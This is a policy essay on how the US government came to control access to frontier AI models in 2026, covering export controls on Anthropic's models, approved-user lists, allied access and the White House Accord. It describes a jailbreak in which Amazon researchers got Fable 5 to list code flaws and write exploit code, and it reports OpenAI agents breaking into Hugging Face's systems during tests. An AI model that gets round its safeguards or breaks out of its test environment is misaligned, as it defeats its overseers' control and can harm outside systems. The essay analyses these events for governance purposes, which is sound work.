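Competition law can also weaken an industry body's penalties. King and Lenox note that it often restricts how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint code. Expelling a company from an association is effective if the company needs membership to do business, but that need also makes expulsion legally risky. Nuclear companies had less to fear because, as the Oil & Gas Journal pointed out, regulated utilities face fewer antitrust concerns than oil companies do. AI companies, which compete intensely, would be more like the oil companies in this respect.

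Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on launches. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. A warning that a certain request defeats a model's safeguards fits that description, but a message that a company will postpone its next model until March reveals a business plan.

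Official guidance on broader cooperation has become less clear. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, they asked for public comment on new guidance. Bloomberg reported in April that AI companies were limiting what they shared about copied models because they were unsure what the existing rules allowed.

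Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by making product decisions separately. An independent body could publish a safety test that any developer may use, and each company could decide alone whether to release a model that failed it. The companies would avoid discussing prices, customers or launch dates. Before putting an agreement into effect, they could also describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object.

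A chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if competitors do the same takes some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission has treated even an unanswered invitation to collude as unlawful, including one that a company made to a competitor during a public call with investors. That case concerned prices, and a call for caution about a dangerous model is easier to defend. The offer is safest when addressed to lawmakers, because American antitrust law generally protects competitors who lobby together. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory six-month delay that they could not safely agree on among themselves.

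## What changed when the US government began deciding who gets access?

Congress has passed no law on who may use the most capable AI models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration started deciding this itself. It issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, and by July it was reportedly approving which organisations got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government could act within hours and had intelligence that the companies lacked. But it published no criteria for choosing users, and it delayed access for allies that Anthropic had been preparing to admit.

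### From a Pentagon dispute to an executive order

The administration was in conflict with Anthropic before Project Glasswing. In March, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for military contractors. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was worried about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

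In April, the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while parts of the government were still waiting for access. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported two weeks after the launch that the main civilian cybersecurity agency did not have the model. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies.

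President Trump set out a more orderly process in his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

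The order describes this process as voluntary and says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but noted how much official structure it created.

Critics had faulted Project Glasswing because Anthropic mostly chose large suppliers. One part of the order addressed this by telling the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

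Officials had until 1 August to design the process for reviewing models. They faced their first hard case ten days after Trump signed the order, before the process existed.

### How one letter switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use. Only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

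Lutnick used *export controls*, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), he required a licence before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The letter therefore covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian engineer in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

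Americans could still legally have used both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Suppose an American software company has 200 employees, 12 of them foreign nationals, and its programming tools send everyone's requests to Fable 5 through one account. Anthropic can see the account but not which employee is making a request, so it must cut off all 200 or risk the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the same problem affects AI agents and other software that use a model in the background.

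Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that evening and left its other models running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users of the older Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access.

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. The Commerce Department can send an "is-informed" letter telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first publishing a general rule. Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and another to stop technology from reaching foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified several problems:

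- In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export, as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or code. Fable 5's customers used it remotely.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
- The rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

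A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, leaving a court little time to rule. A short, severe restriction can therefore do much of its damage before a court decides whether it was lawful.

### What each side said about the evidence

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The resulting list contained a few minor, already public flaws that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if the government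 recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws in further tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

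Anthropic admitted that its safeguards should have blocked the request. It had set them to also refuse many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. In its view, Amazon's researchers had entered this safety margin but gone no further.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter did not explain the evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks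 denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Officials also told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned the suspicion to the company.

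Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic described what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while the government feared what an enemy might obtain if the safeguards failed more badly. The later tests show that the reported answers gave attackers almost nothing new, but the tests cannot rule out that a more skilled attacker could have taken the method further.

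Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Classified evidence of Chinese use could have justified the order, but outsiders cannot assess it.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government therefore got a stronger safeguard, but it mostly blocked help that attackers could already get from weaker models.

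The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it in an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With a shared scale, officials and the company could at least have identified which score they disagreed on before the model was shut down.

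### Access for approved customers

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a specified list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including large American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The government was now deciding access by employer instead of nationality, which made the restriction much easier to apply.

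Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This made some sense because the government could vet 100 institutions but not the hundreds of millions of people who might use Fable 5.

OpenAI accepted similar limits the same day. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, objected that political appointees were deciding who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

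The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to let officials test major new models and their safeguards before release, to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations.

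In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partners in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. "Voluntary" means little when a company has just seen the government shut down a rival's product within hours, because the company has an obvious reason to agree even if no official threatens it.

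By September, companies were eager to join the administration's "trusted partner" programme, which offered access to advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A list like this can give a bank or security company an advantage over its competitors, and therefore a reason to seek political favour. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that AI companies would spend their time pleasing regulators instead of customers.

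Anthropic's October tiers made it clearer how to qualify for access, because most applicants now have written requirements, which the earlier government list did not provide.

### What happened to ENISA and other allies

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost a place in Project Glasswing that it expected but apparently had not yet taken up. Anthropic offered it access after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, but the EU first had to arrange suitable security. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA's next meeting with Anthropic was due on 18 June, six days after the American directive.

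ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Washington caused only part of the delay, since Anthropic and the EU had also spent months negotiating how the agency could use the model. The delay mattered because an open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in British government tests became available about five months after Mythos 5's release, and ENISA had spent roughly three of those months without access.

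The directive alarmed politicians in several allied countries. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to the best models has become a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. They doubt that most countries could solve this by building their own models. The cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that could match a $1 billion project today would need $8 billion to $43 billion to match its equivalent in three years. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such systems.

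Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial remedies, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects, and open-weight models, which a country can run on its own computers and which nobody in Washington could switch off. However, the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a European government that relied on them would replace its dependence on the US with a different kind of dependence on China. They also note that most successful break-ins still exploit basic mistakes. A hospital can greatly reduce its risk by patching its computers and changing default passwords, without using a frontier model.

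The European Commission began planning its own arrangements in July and is working with ENISA on a system for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would remove one source of delay, because the EU would already have a safe place to use the next model, but it would not oblige an American company or the US government to supply that model.

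### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
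2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests in the summer. Under the accord, monitoring should detect an agent leaving its test environment, and the internal team should regularly check that the monitoring works. If both failed, the outside auditor might find the weakness and report it to directors who could demand a repair.

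The accord contains no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord is therefore government-encouraged self-governance rather than co-regulation, although the Federal Trade Commission might still treat a broken promise as deceptive.

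The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions that future laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but sets no date for them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, Mascellino reported. The accord describes the outside assessment only in broad terms, so until the companies settle on a common standard, their audits will be hard to compare.

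None of the four layers concerns who may use a model. A company could comply with every part of the accord and still refuse a water utility access without explanation.

### Company control, informal government control and a statute

The first two columns below describe what happened in 2026. The third describes what a well-designed law could provide, since Congress has not created such a process. The comparison somewhat favours the law, because a real one would have faults that are not shown here.

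| | Company control | Informal government control | Statutory process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Few in April; detailed since October | Classified threshold; no published criteria for the partner list | Could require them |
| Reasons given | General reasons for limits; no promised reasons for a refusal | A broad security concern, with little evidence in the letter | Could require written reasons, with secret evidence kept separate |
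| Appeal | Apply again to the company | Negotiate or sue | Could provide a fast independent review |
| Treatment of allies | Mostly American partners at first; some allies admitted later | Blocked in June, with slow and partial restoration | Depends on the law; could guarantee a route for allies |
| Speed | Decisions in days or weeks | Hours to block a model; two weeks to restore some access | Slow to create; could include emergency powers |
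| Expertise | Knows the model best | Knows more about foreign attackers | Depends on staff and funding |

The best argument for company control is that more than one company can make the decision. If Anthropic and OpenAI each mistakenly refused 10 percent of honest applicants, and their mistakes were independent, only 1 percent would be refused by both. If both companies instead used the same government list, and that list mistakenly excluded 10 percent of honest applicants, the full 10 percent would be refused by both.

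Criminals benefit from the same arithmetic. If two companies each wrongly admit 2 percent of criminals, a criminal who applies to both has almost a 4 percent chance of getting into at least one. With a single list, the chance is 2 percent. Company control is therefore more attractive when the main danger is leaving defenders without help, and less attractive when one malicious user could cause a disaster.

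The case for government control is stronger when officials know something that a company does not. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign army has stolen an approved company's password, and it may be unable to explain how it found out. The government can also restrict every developer at once, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. Voters can eventually replace the government, although American voters have little reason to punish it for neglecting foreign users, such as a French hospital.

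In June, the administration did not use these advantages very convincingly. Its public case relied on a report from Amazon, which already worked closely with Anthropic. The administration also restricted only one developer at first. An official told Axios that no other company's model was as dangerous. That may have been true, but the public had no threshold to compare the models with.

A statute could let the government act quickly while limiting its discretion. For example, it might let officials suspend a model for 72 hours, after which a judge with access to classified evidence would have to approve any extension. Under such a law, the suspension on the evening of 12 June would have expired on 15 June unless the government had persuaded the judge to extend it. The judge could have asked whether weaker models gave the same answers, which Anthropic later tested. Officials could have shown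 the judge any good evidence of Chinese use without making it public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want some kind of federal law. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a federal proposal on 2 June that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Both companies stand to benefit from regulation, since large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones. But predictable rules would also have protected their customers from a sudden shutdown.

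A statute's main weakness is that technology may overtake it. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had made the principles in an earlier congressional report obsolete. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the right to reasons for a decision and the right to appeal into the law, while letting an expert agency update the technical threshold. A permanent process would still give officials a power that a future administration might abuse, so the quality of the appeal would matter at least as much as that of the tests.

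### Did Anthropic's restriction invite government control?

Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", and that this had frightened everyone. He also accepted that the warning had some truth to it. An administration official later used Mythos's abilities as the benchmark for which future models would need to go through the government.

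The restriction may also have made government control easier in practice. Project Glasswing already had a list of approved users and a way to exclude everyone else. Officials could therefore demand changes to the list, which they could not have done with an open-weight model.

But the order of events is weak evidence that the restriction caused the intervention. The Pentagon dispute began before Project Glasswing, so the administration had another reason to distrust Anthropic. A jailbreak in Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public, immediately triggered the intervention in June. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the same officials might have intervened sooner.

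OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public in April, and the government did not order its withdrawal even though the model did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in a simulated attack. Anthropic's warnings may have attracted more attention than the models' abilities, or officials may have trusted OpenAI more or seen a larger difference between the models. By late June, the government was also limiting GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company could face government control without having restricted its previous model as severely as Anthropic had.

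Internal documents could better show whether Anthropic invited government controls. The case that it did would be much stronger if early drafts of the executive order cited Project Glasswing as a model, or if officials began planning controls only after Amodei's warning. If planning began earlier, or followed the government's own tests, Anthropic's decision to restrict access would matter less. On the public evidence, that decision probably drew officials' attention and gave them a convenient method, but the models' growing abilities might have led to government control anyway.

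Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the June directive could make AI developers less open with the government. A company that expects to lose control of its product if it warns the government candidly has a reason to understate the next model's dangers, even if that expectation is wrong.
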